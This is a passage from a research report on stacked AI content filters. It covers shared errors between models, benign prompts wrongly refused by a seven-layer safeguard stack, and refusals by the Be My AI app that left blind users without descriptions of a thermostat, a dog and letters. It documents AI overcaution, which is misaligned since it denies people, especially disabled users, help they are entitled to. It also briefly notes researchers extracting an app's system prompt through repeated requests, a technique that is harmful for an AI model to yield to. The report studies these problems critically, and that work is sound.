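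*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) addresses that question more directly. The researchers had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They took the judgements from the models' written answers and from two methods of reading the models' internal activity. With the first internal method, choosing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

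Each model's error rate also matters. Gorbett and colleagues found that joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, a much wider range than the difference between model families. A company that chooses a second filter only because another vendor makes it may gain very little protection if that filter is less accurate.

A similar change in φ would also make little difference to false refusals. In the health app, where the two filters wrongly block 4% and 5% of benign requests, a fall in φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the share blocked by the stack from about 7.3% to 7.7%, or roughly 4 more in every 1,000 benign requests. This is only an illustration, since judging factual claims is a different task from judging whether a health question is harmful.

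### False refusals in an assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards, and theirs is the only experiment here that measured false refusals both layer by layer and in the complete stack. They used 100 benign prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones and another 400 from a benchmark for excessive refusals.

| Share of benign prompts refused | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
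| The model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Refused by at least one layer, tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the layers refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| The same prediction, counting the model's own refusals once | About 68% | About 92% |
| The assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The layers share fewer mistakes than the test results suggest. In at least one of the separate tests, 60% of the prompts were refused, compared with the 81% expected if the layers made mistakes independently. Much of this gap arises because the researchers tested each layer with the same model behind it, so every layer's rate includes prompts that the model would have refused anyway. The 81% prediction therefore treats one model's refusals as seven independent sources of error.

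Recalculating from the published rates, with the model's own refusals counted only once, lowers the prediction to about 68%. This assumes that each layer's refusals include all of the model's own, which may not be exactly true of layers that change the prompt. With only 100 prompts, the difference between 60% and 68% could be due to chance. For the 400 prompts, the same recalculation gives about 92%, close to the 90% in the separate tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the safeguards themselves wrongly refuse the same benign prompts.

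The assembled stack, however, refused all 60 of the prompts that at least one layer had refused in separate tests, plus 23 that no layer had refused. On the larger set, it refused 398 of 400. The researchers attribute most of this to two layers. One adds a cautious instruction to the model, and the other replaces the prompt with several altered copies and takes a majority vote on the results. Together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. Two further layers judged the model's internal activity after it had changed.

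One layer was a guard model, the layer most like a product an owner might add from another vendor. In separate tests with the guard model in place, 26 of the 100 prompts went unanswered. But removing it from the stack lowered the refusal rate only from 83% to 82%, because other layers already refused nearly everything it would have blocked.

The researchers found that the layers' failures on harmful prompts overlapped, but could not attribute this to similarities between particular pairs of safeguards.

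These results are a reason to test combinations of filters before relying on them, but they shouldn't be used to predict how commercial products will behave. The main model was Vicuna-7B, from 2023. When the team repeated the experiment with Llama 2, also an old model, the stack refused every benign prompt, which no company would accept in a working product. Customers who rent a model usually can't install layers that read its internal activity. One team also chose and ran all seven layers, so the experiment can't show how filters tuned by separate companies for their own purposes would interact.

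### Why filters might share mistakes

Shared training data is a likely cause of shared mistakes, because vendors draw on the same public collections of labelled text. Auditors suspect that Amazon's filter was trained on Jigsaw's comments, and one of the pretraining classifiers in the study by Stranisci and colleagues was also trained on Jigsaw's data.

Bommasani and colleagues tested this cause using models that make predictions about credit and income, not content filters. They trained one group of models on the same sample of people, and another group on separate samples from the same population, one for each model. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the models that shared a sample generally failed more of the same people. If content filters behave this way, a customer could not detect shared failures by comparing vendors' accuracy figures.

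**Word lists and associations** have some support from tests on filters themselves. Comparing prompts with and without "nude" comes close to an experiment, although the researchers didn't change only that word in each prompt. The agreement between guard models and the sexual word list fits the same explanation, but it is only a correlation, and text that contains sexual words may also be more explicit. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a single guard model, includes an error analysis in which the model flagged harmless prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively.

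**A common base model** could give two filters the same misunderstandings before either vendor adds its own training. Kim and colleagues' results for shared architecture support this. But Bommasani and colleagues found that image classifiers adapted from one large shared model were less likely to fail the same people than classifiers trained from scratch on a narrow dataset. They suggest that the shared model's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of the small dataset. A common base also can't explain why MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more than any other pair of the three guard models, since MD-Judge is built on a Mistral model and Qwen3Guard on one of Alibaba's own.

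**Similar policies** can lead accurate filters to block the same benign request. In 2024, all five image companies whose rules Riccio and colleagues compared prohibited explicit nudity, violence, harassment and "shocking" content. Differences in policy can also make filters disagree. Only OpenAI's rules listed politics as a restricted subject, and only its DALL-E 3 restricted the political portraits. But OpenAI's rules were also the only ones that listed health, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 restricted health prompts most. A vendor's published policy is therefore an unreliable guide to what its filter will block.

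Stranisci and colleagues likewise attribute Llama Guard's low agreement with the other two guard models to its categories, which come from Meta's usage policy. They did not test this by giving all three models the same policy. That experiment should be feasible because many guard models read their list of prohibited categories as part of the prompt.

Mistakes in the test data can also make filters look more alike than they are. If a labeller wrongly marks a harmful prompt as safe, every filter that correctly flags it appears to make the same false positive. *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. Anyone who measures φ should therefore reread the items both filters seem to get wrong, because those items are more likely to have doubtful labels.

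### Algorithmic monoculture and its critics

Shared mistakes do the most damage to a person whom every service turns away. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The analogy is with farming, where one disease can destroy every field if all the farmers grow the same crop.

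Their main result is that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and nothing unexpected happens. They imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, the second firm to hire takes the next name on a list with the same mistakes, whereas a fresh ranking would have added new information. Under certain conditions, the two people they hire are worse on average than if both firms had used their own less accurate rankings.

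This result depends on firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't carry over to health apps. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention a concern that does apply, though they don't model it. If everyone uses the same algorithm, a person it rejects may be rejected everywhere.

Bommasani and colleagues measure this kind of repeated exclusion by dividing the rate of systemic failures by the rate expected by chance. The highest possible ratio falls as the error rate rises. If two apps rely on one filter that wrongly blocks 5% of requests, both fail on the same 5%, while independent filters with that error rate would both fail on only 0.25%, so the ratio is 20. If the shared filter wrongly blocked half of all requests, the ratio would be only 2, although ten times as many requests would fail in both apps. An auditor should therefore publish the share of requests that fail everywhere alongside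 the ratio.

In Bommasani and colleagues' tests, the concentration was also greater for individuals than for racial groups. Most audits of moderation APIs compare only group averages, so they could miss people whose way of describing their condition triggers one filter after another.

The same people can be excluded repeatedly even when the models come from several vendors. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of the rejections were presumably correct, because any competent model would rank unsuitable applicants low. By contrast, no filter has a good reason to block a benign health question.

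Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper) defend shared algorithms on grounds besides the fixed number of jobs. They reject the idea that a shared algorithm is always more likely to exclude an entire social group. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, using one of them everywhere guarantees that a group is shut out, while a mixture might not. But if none of them has such an extreme bias, a single algorithm can't exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could because of how the different rankings combine.

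Hedden and Raghavan also object that arguments for using many algorithms often assume the algorithms make independent errors. They consider this implausible because developers train the algorithms on overlapping data, and the evidence on filters fits their objection well. The two also point out that one system could combine several algorithms, for example by averaging their scores, and do as well as or better than the separate algorithms. A stack is much stricter than an average because any one filter can block a request.

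Hedden and Raghavan use film awards as an example of opportunities that are not limited in number. Every jury can honour the same actor, so if all the juries used the same ranking, fewer actors would win anything. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the problem, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winners were always the same. They leave medicine to future research.

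Competition could also help users of health apps, since an app could attract users by answering questions its rivals refuse. But its owner would have to change the filter that blocks those questions. If that filter is the provider's and can't be changed, the owner would have to switch providers, which would help only with questions the new provider's filter doesn't also block.

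## What do stacked filters withhold from disabled people about health, bodies and sex?

AI apps have refused to describe faces, bodies and private letters to blind people, who may otherwise have to ask someone what a picture shows. Respondents to a disability survey have also objected to censored captions and picture descriptions. No published study seems to compare how often filters block disabled and non-disabled people. Each block can still be worse for a disabled person, who may then have to show an intimate photograph or a medical letter to a relative or a stranger. The evidence comes from one well-documented app, a diary study of a single model, interviews and surveys. None of it measures a stack of filters from different vendors.

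### Faces, a bikini and a thermostat

Be My Eyes connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers, who look through the user's phone camera and answer questions. In March 2023 the company began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the user's photographs instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the app until early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting a total of about 25,000 descriptions a day.

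Jonathan Mosen, the blind head of an employment agency, was an early tester and used the app in a hotel bathroom to find out which dispenser held the shampoo. The Deccan Herald reported that the app later stopped describing people's faces to him and gave privacy as the reason. OpenAI's model could recognise some public figures, and Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data. OpenAI also worried that the model would say things it shouldn't about someone's gender or emotional state. Microsoft's Bing chatbot used the same technology and also hid faces, so switching to it would not have helped.

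Face descriptions returned for a few days in September 2023. By then testers were complaining about other refusals in the comments on *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products that Be My Eyes now owns. A user called Michael photographed his dog, and the app replied that it couldn't describe the picture because of community guidelines and content moderation. He took an almost identical photo, and the app described the dog. When he asked for more detail about a photo of his wife in a bikini, the app replied that it was a respectful AI and wanted to preserve the privacy of people in photos. His wife laughed and said she wouldn't have posed in a bikini on a beach if she wanted privacy.

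Another user in a cold hotel room couldn't find the controls on the thermostat, so he photographed it and asked the app how to make the room warmer. He recalled the app replying that it wasn't allowed to tell him because of a safety constraint. He called a volunteer instead and learned that he had missed the thermostat's raised, arrow-shaped buttons.

On 11 September the problem got worse. Michael went back to a family photo of his nephew holding a dog, which the app had already described well. This time it described the image as a placeholder with the words "This image was blocked because it may contain sensitive content". He got the same reply for every photo he tried, including one of a birthday card from his grandmother, and several other users reported it too. Some software had evidently replaced the photo with a notice, which the model then described, but Michael couldn't tell from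 the reply whose software it was.

### Which company blocked the pictures

A week later Be My Eyes, the app's owner, published an explanation, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company said that OpenAI's engine might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions because of legitimate privacy considerations, and that it shared its users' frustration. It wanted the model to describe faces, not to identify people, and was working with OpenAI on a long-term solution. It warned that in the meantime its own attempts at a fix might temporarily break the app or make it refuse some images.

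This explains the hidden faces but not every refusal. The placeholder could have come from OpenAI's restriction or from Be My Eyes trying to work around it. The reply about the bikini sounds like the model's own wording, so the model may have been trained to refuse or the app's instructions may have caused it. The message about the dog mentioned content moderation, which suggests a separate filter. The thermostat refusal is the hardest to explain. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the app for safety matters such as crossing the street, and the model may have applied a similar caution much too broadly. All of this is guesswork based on users' accounts of what the app told them.

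The accounts also come from very few people. Only Michael reported the dog, the bikini and the first placeholder, and he was testing an unfinished product, so the thread can't show how common such refusals were.

A week after Be My Eyes' statement, OpenAI responded in its system card that it was designing safeguards to let the app describe people's faces without naming them, because of the benefits for blind and low-vision users. Few app owners could hope for such an exception. Be My Eyes was one of OpenAI's first partners for image descriptions, whereas Müller, the developer of the transcription tool for psychologists, had to ask Microsoft's support staff.

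### Blind users who defended the limits

Some of the blind users in the AppleVis thread thought the restrictions were reasonable. Martin, who had been sighted for 35 years, argued that the app was meant to help people with daily life. It was free and had underage users, and he thought its makers had no duty to describe sexual material. Another user expected the companies to be cautious because one offended person could start a damaging news story. The man with the thermostat wrote that blind people could lose the technology if a child used the app to look at an older brother's magazine and a newspaper found out.

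Michael answered that the definition of adult content is subjective, and that blind people have as much right to it as sighted people. Another critic cared less about the content than about who made the decision, and argued that adults, not the AI or its developers, should decide what they look at. Two users suggested a compromise in which people could turn on explicit descriptions in the settings.

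That setting might have solved the problem with the bikini photo, but it would not have helped with the dog, the thermostat or the birthday card, which aren't adult content. If the decision came from OpenAI's filter, Be My Eyes would also have needed OpenAI's agreement to offer the setting.

By 2025, Be My Eyes had apparently decided to allow adult content. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) used repeated requests and other tricks to make the app reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that an app's owner gives the model. The extracted text includes the line "You are allowed to describe adult content", along with instructions to transcribe any text in a picture word for word if the user asks and to suggest calling a volunteer if the model isn't sure of an answer. The researchers kept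 the line about adult content in the modified prompt they used for their experiment.

A model can make mistakes when it recites its instructions, so the prompt's wording may not be exact. More importantly, an instruction to the model doesn't turn off a separate provider filter, so the prompt is good evidence of what Be My Eyes wanted in 2025 but not of what its users received. It is unclear whether the app would describe the bikini photo in late 2026.

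### Two weeks of refusals

The closest thing to a refusal rate for blind users comes from a two-week diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, the researchers recruited 20 blind and low-vision adults, nearly all of them in the United States, to use an app they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants took a photo, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about it. The researchers later identified the questions that could be answered from the photo and checked how the model had handled each one.

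| What the model did | All 549 answerable questions | The 156 questions about text |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly or partly correctly | 63% | 41% |
| Gave some or only false information | 22% | 35% |
| Said that it couldn't provide the information | 11% | 18% |
| Ignored the question or didn't respond | 4% | 6% |

The model refused 59 questions, or about three per participant. It refused 18% of questions about text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive, and 8% of other questions. The participants' texts included prescriptions, personal letters and tax documents, which are the texts people would least like to show someone else.

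The refusals were inconsistent. One participant got a complete transcription of a letter about his salary, while the model refused to read similar details to another. A third participant got several refusals when she asked about gender or eye colour, but two others easily got information about their own appearance. Another participant accidentally avoided a refusal by misspelling his request for a description of a man.

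The researchers hadn't added any restrictions of their own, so the app didn't cause the refusals. These were written replies, which suggests that most came from the model's training. If a provider filter had returned an error, the researchers would probably have counted it as a failure to respond.

No sighted people took part, so the 11% refusal rate doesn't mean that blind people get more refusals than others. The participants were also experienced users of such apps, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o.

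False answers were about twice as common as refusals, and some were dangerous, such as a wrong dose for a medicine. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that when text was unreadable, the model gave a confident answer instead of refusing. Its refusals concerned private information rather than accuracy, so they did little to protect anyone from a wrong dose.

### Captions, speech devices and intellectual disability

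Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed a much larger group of 1,735 American adults who used AI, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Quagmire*). A follow-up report, *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), covers their answers about picture descriptions, captions and speech devices. It gives no refusal rate, but some respondents brought up censorship when asked what developers should improve.

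A sighted respondent with a physical disability had no objection to parental controls but wanted AI to describe virtually any photo without refusing because of adult content. A deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent asked developers not to censor captions, even in media that children might watch. The foundation now recommends that developers never censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent. But the report quotes only these two complaints about censorship, and its main themes were accuracy, accessibility, new features and privacy, so censorship was evidently not most respondents' biggest problem with AI.

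Censored captions are unfair to deaf viewers, who lose words that everyone else in the room can hear. If a captioning tool masked the names of body parts during a sex-education class, deaf students would miss the substance of the lesson. Captions can also leave out speech for reasons unrelated to harm. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cripping AI* that some captioning systems remove stuttered speech by default, although many people who stutter would like the option of a word-for-word version.

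The survey includes less about augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices, which some people with speech disabilities use to talk. Only 27 respondents had one. They mostly suggested more natural voices, and the report mentions no complaints about filters. But some AAC apps have begun to use AI to predict what the user is typing, and one respondent wanted those predictions to make better use of context. If the model making the predictions sat behind a content filter, a block could stop someone from talking about sex or pain with a partner or doctor. That would be a more serious failure than a chatbot declining to answer a question.

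People with intellectual disabilities are almost absent from this evidence. Only nine of the 1,735 respondents had an intellectual disability, although the survey was available in plain language, and nearly three quarters of the sample had a university degree. Little is therefore known about how filters affect people who need short, literal explanations of puberty, contraception or consent.

Disabled people also have reasons to want filters. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) held interviews and focus groups with 23 disabled social media users about tools for hiding ableist comments (those prejudiced against disabled people). The participants were concerned that AI would wrongly hide posts about disability, such as those containing reclaimed words. Most preferred to choose which types of ableist comment to filter, and they liked content warnings because they could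 then decide whether to look. The study examined what people expect from filters and didn't measure any filter's mistakes.

### Questions about sex

Refusals to discuss sex affect everyone, so they should be kept separate from problems specific to disability. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how language models refuse requests, includes an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024. A user who wanted casual sex asked how to access popular dating apps. The model replied that its design prevented it from engaging with explicit sexual content or promoting casual sexual encounters. The user hadn't asked for anything explicit, and a disabled person looking for a partner would have got the same unhelpful answer as anyone else. But this is a single response from an old model, and current chatbots may well answer such questions, along with many medical questions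 about sex.

Questions about sex and disability often have to be more explicit than questions about dating apps. Someone who has lost sensation after a spinal cord injury may want to know what kinds of touch can still cause arousal. Someone with a catheter may need to know how to manage it during sex. A blind person who wants to know whether a genital sore looks infected has to send a photograph of it. A filter might therefore block a useful answer but allow a vague one. Azure's filter, for example, could block advice that mentions stimulation.

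People can try to get around this with euphemisms, but then they may get a vaguer answer. Rewording is also harder for someone who types slowly with an AAC device, or who has an intellectual disability and needs plain words. So filters probably cause more trouble for detailed questions about disability and sex than for general ones. None of the studies described here tested this by sending both kinds of question to a filter and counting the blocks.

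### Do filters block disabled people more often?

A filter usually has no information about whether the person asking is disabled. It could still block disabled people more often if it reacted to words about disability, and audits of moderation APIs have found mixed evidence of that. It could also block them more often if they send more of the requests that filters tend to block from anyone.

The second possibility can produce a large difference even if the filter treats everybody alike. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary photos and 10% of photos showing bodies or private documents. In the diary study, about 16% of entries contained sensitive content. If the same is true of a blind person's photos, the filter will wrongly block 3.3% of them. If only 1% of a sighted person's photos are sensitive, it will wrongly block 2.1%. The block rates and the sighted person's 1% are invented,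 but auditors would need to allow for this effect before concluding that a real filter is biased against disabled users.

Blind people also use these tools far more often. According to Hanuschock and Silverman, 51% of blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe pictures do so at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Comparing block rates alone would miss the effect of this heavier use. If 2% of requests are wrongly blocked, someone who asks for ten descriptions a day will run into about six wrongful blocks a month, while someone who asks for one a week will run into about one a year.

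### Why one block can cost more

A sighted person whose app refuses to describe a photo can look at it and see that the refusal was a mistake if, for example, it shows a dog. A blind person may not be sure what the camera captured, so a warning about sensitive content could leave them wondering whether the picture showed something embarrassing. In the foundation's survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users said that a mistake in a description had hurt them, compared with 9% of users without disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this may be because blind users can't check the picture themselves.

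The usual alternative is to ask another person, which means giving up some privacy. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans and found that people were using AI to interpret pregnancy tests and mammograms to keep sensitive matters private. One woman used AI to check that no bra was hanging behind her in a photo before she posted it. Previously she would have sent the picture to her mother or a friend. Interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people by Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, also suggest that AI is beginning to replace asking a relative to read a label or describe a scene.

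If the AI refuses to read a pregnancy test, the user may have to go back to asking someone, and that person will learn the result first. Some people would rather not know than let a parent or partner find out. Others may have a friend they don't mind asking, so how much a refusal matters depends a great deal on who is available.

Be My Eyes offers its volunteers as a backup when the AI can't process an image. This worked well for the thermostat but is a poor solution for intimate pictures. In another AppleVis post, Martin first told people who wanted adult content described to ask a volunteer, then added that volunteers probably wouldn't want to see it either and that it might be against the rules. Someone who needs help with a photo of a genital rash could have the same difficulty, even though the purpose is medical.

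AI isn't always the more private choice. In the foundation's survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would prefer AI to a human for reading sensitive information if the tool didn't save or share the images. If it shared them with a technology company, the figure fell to 17% among disabled users and 28% among others. Sharma and colleagues interviewed one person who wouldn't use AI on photos taken at an expensive restaurant, for fear of losing disability benefits. Filters can add to these worries if a company stores flagged images or lets its staff review them. Users with these worries might not have chosen AI for a sensitive photo even if no filter had blocked it.

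Some refusals also prevent harm. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 system card that the model interpreted medical images inconsistently and wasn't fit for any medical function. A model that misreads a mammogram could falsely reassure a woman, and a blind user can't easily notice the error. This is a good reason to decline to diagnose cancer, but a much weaker reason to refuse to read out the hospital's letter, since the doctor has already made the diagnosis.

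### Children and people in the photograph

Protecting children is the most common argument for blocking sexual content, and regulators take it seriously. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four providers of AI companions, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. An app that describes photographs to blind people can have child users too. If it described pornography to anyone who asked, blind children could get those descriptions as easily as adults.

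A filter that blocks all sexual content blocks it for adults too, and may keep teenagers from information they need about their own bodies. Asking for proof of age would separate adults from children, but the check can exclude disabled people. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, a physically disabled job applicant described having to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face. They couldn't hold the phone or turn their head to the right, and needed a caregiver's help. With a similar age check, some disabled adults would have to involve a caregiver before they could ask a private question about sex.

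The people in the pictures also have something to lose. A stranger on a train hasn't agreed to let an AI company analyse their face, and an app that could name strangers would be useful to stalkers. Tang and colleagues accept that bystanders' interests matter, but point out that safeguards can withhold information blind people need, including who someone is. They call for a policy that takes both into account. They propose how to develop AI, but don't measure how often safeguards withhold this information.

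Describing a face is less intrusive than identifying it. Be My Eyes asked only for descriptions, and OpenAI reported that its model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. An app could therefore describe a woman as smiling without identifying her. Descriptions can still do harm if the model gets someone's gender or mood wrong, though a sighted passer-by can make the same mistake. Refusing to describe a face doesn't keep the picture from the AI company, because the user has already sent it.

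The privacy argument for refusing to describe an image is strongest when a user wants to know a stranger's name. It is far weaker when the photograph shows a dead relative, which one Be My AI tester was deeply grateful to have described, or when a wife sitting beside her husband wants him to hear about her bikini. When the picture shows only the user's own body or a letter addressed to them, a refusal usually protects no one else's privacy.

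## Who is responsible when no single company chose the outcome?

When a stack wrongly blocks a question, the provider and the application's owner usually share the responsibility, but the user often has no practical way to hold either to account. The provider chose the filter and how much to reveal about its blocks, while the owner chose the provider and what the user sees. European law gives people some rights to an explanation and to complain, though these may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. No court appears to have applied disability law to an AI content filter. The evidence consists of laws, philosophical arguments and a study of consumer products, and includes no measurements of a stack of filters from different vendors.

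### The argument for a responsibility gap

Suppose the health app refuses to answer the question about sex after a spinal cord injury. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no party both made the decision and is answerable for it. The argument that this refusal creates one has four premises:

1. The provider set the filter's threshold but doesn't know the app's users.
2. The app's owner knows its users but didn't set the threshold.
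3. The user can't tell which company's filter blocked the question.
4. A company is responsible for a harm only if it controlled the decision and could foresee the effect.

If all four are true, neither company is responsible, and the user wouldn't know where to complain even if one of them were.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, when writing about machines that learn. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes the original definition, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought that society must either ban such machines or accept the gap.

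The provider of a content filter can't predict every block, but it can measure how often the filter blocks benign medical questions and set the threshold accordingly. When filters from several vendors are stacked, responsibility can be harder to assign because of the "many hands" problem from business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes a similar "problem of many things", in which interacting technologies make the responsible party harder to find. Someone may still be responsible even when they are hard to identify.

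### What each company knew and chose

A provider can foresee wrongful blocks without knowing any individual user. Regulators expect a drug company to know the common side effects of its drugs, even though it never meets most of the people who take them. Microsoft's definitions of sexual and self-harm content mention medical uses, so Microsoft clearly expected medical text to reach its filters. Microsoft can't know whether a particular question comes from a patient, and that uncertainty may excuse a single mistake but not a failure to measure the error rate.

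The owner's control over the threshold depends on the platform. Amazon's customers can turn off its general filters, so an owner who knows that one of them blocks patients' questions and leaves it on has made a choice. Most Azure customers can loosen their filters but not turn them off. But every owner decides how much to test before launch and what the app displays after a block. A health app could at least give the phone number of a clinic.

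The owner also chose the provider, but that choice gives the owner real control only if they can compare filters in advance. Vendors' accuracy figures don't show how often a filter blocks benign health questions, and switching later can be expensive. Bell's start-up had already spent a year on its product when Microsoft refused it an exemption.

Users usually can't tell which filter blocked them because of decisions the companies made. If the provider reports a category and the app shows only "Something went wrong", the app's owner is responsible for the missing explanation. If the provider reports nothing, the owner has no explanation to pass on.

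Shared responsibility therefore describes most wrongful blocks better than a gap does. The shares differ from case to case:

| What happened | Who bears more of the responsibility |
|---|---|
| The owner could have loosened the filter but never tested it | The owner |
| The owner reported a repeated error in a filter it couldn't change | The provider |
| The provider tightened a filter without warning | The provider |
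| The provider gave a reason, but the app hid it | The owner, for the lack of explanation |

### Could either company have prevented the block?

One way to test for a responsibility gap is to ask whether anyone could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible in this "counterfactual" sense.

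In the worked example with an error correlation of 0.5, both of the health app's filters would have blocked 231 of the 660 wrongly blocked requests. Neither company could have prevented those blocks alone, so by this test neither is responsible for them.

The result is the opposite when harmful content gets through both filters. Either filter could have stopped it alone, so both companies could have prevented the harm. By this test, a two-filter stack leaves a gap in responsibility only for wrongful blocks.

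But the test is too lenient when two parties make the same mistake. Suppose two caretakers each wrongly lock one of the two doors along a corridor. Neither could have let a trapped person out by leaving their own door open, but both are at fault. Similarly, both companies are responsible for blocking the 231 requests, because each company's filter should have let them through.

Giving one company the final decision would make responsibility clearer. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), the philosophers Braham and van Hees proved that a group combining its members' judgements can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" only if one member decides everything. Fragmentation means that different people answer for different parts of the outcome. The result doesn't apply directly to filters, but the same trade-off arises. If a provider only labelled content and left the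 blocking to the owner, the owner would clearly be answerable for every block, but the provider would lose its protection against careless or dishonest owners.

### Replies from philosophers

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think responsibility gaps can't be closed, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can deal with the uncertainty. Deflationists have a good case when a harm is visible, because courts can divide the blame among several companies. Their case is weaker for filters, because a patient who gets a polite refusal and gives up has little evidence to show a court and may not know that a filter was involved.

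Other philosophers separate responsibility from fault. Tigard emphasises the responsibility to put things right in future, and Goetze argues that people can take responsibility for a system's actions because they are closely involved with it. On either view, the health app's owner could have a duty to investigate a block that the provider caused. This is reasonable as long as the provider gives the owner enough information to do so.

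Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, moral explanation, public accountability and the duty to prevent harm. With stacked filters, there is usually someone to blame, but it is less clear who must explain a block to the user or prevent the next one. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends a concrete division of labour for problems like this.

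Dividing blame fairly between two companies would still overlook harm that comes from the market as a whole. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) adopts the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a "bottleneck", a decision point that controls access to opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Fishkin thinks society should often widen severe bottlenecks even when they have a good justification.

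A provider filter used by many health apps could be a bottleneck of this kind. The bottleneck matters more to a blind person who would otherwise have to show a private photograph to someone else than to a person who can easily find the answer on a website or ask a doctor. On this view, a provider with many customers should take more care than a small one, even if their filters are equally accurate.

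### What companies' terms assign to customers

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago examined how AI companies divide responsibility in their written policies. They analysed policies collected between September and December 2024 for 14 American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Thirteen of the tools had disclaimers about responsibility for what they generate, and 12 had policies that held users ultimately liable for their prompts and the results.

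These rules were for consumers, and the team excluded policies for developers. But the contracts that application owners sign are similar. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic made customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suited their purpose. An owner can judge the answers it receives, but not those that a provider's filter has withheld.

Usage policies can also give an owner duties without matching control. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A clinic could meet that condition by having a doctor review every answer, but the policy didn't entitle it to a more lenient filter. Müller's transcription tool was limited to authenticated clinicians, but Azure still blocked their notes.

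Owners can also face consequences for decisions they don't control. For example, OpenAI can end a customer's access over requests that OpenAI alone classifies as high-risk. An owner can reduce the risk of losing access by screening its users, but screening doesn't prevent false positives.

### Explanations and appeals

Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal without going to court, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts rather than blocked prompts or answers. Only three invited feedback from users who thought a block was wrong. The image generator DreamStudio told users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

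Gao and colleagues also collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in creative work with six of the tools, and analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. Users complained about false positives in five tools, unclear explanations in five, and poor handling of appeals in three. One person had waited five months to recover an OpenAI account. Another had stopped using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, for fear of setting off more warnings.

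Asking the chatbot for an explanation didn't help much. When a user's pencil sketch of a fox disappeared, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why. Other users got reasons that made no sense, and one pointed out that ChatGPT would make up an explanation from the prompt. So a patient who asks a health app why it refused a request could get a confident answer that blames the wrong layer.

Like the developers' complaints on support forums, these posts show what can go wrong but not how often. Users of three of the tools also praised the filters for stopping harmful content. The study covered stories and pictures rather than health questions, and companies may have improved their appeals since 2024. Social media platforms aren't a good model for improving appeals. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only two, Reddit and X, described appeals when discussing their moderation of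 AI-generated content.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one in its work. The health app's owner would usually be a provider, as would the company that makes the underlying model. A clinic that offered the app to its patients would be a deployer.

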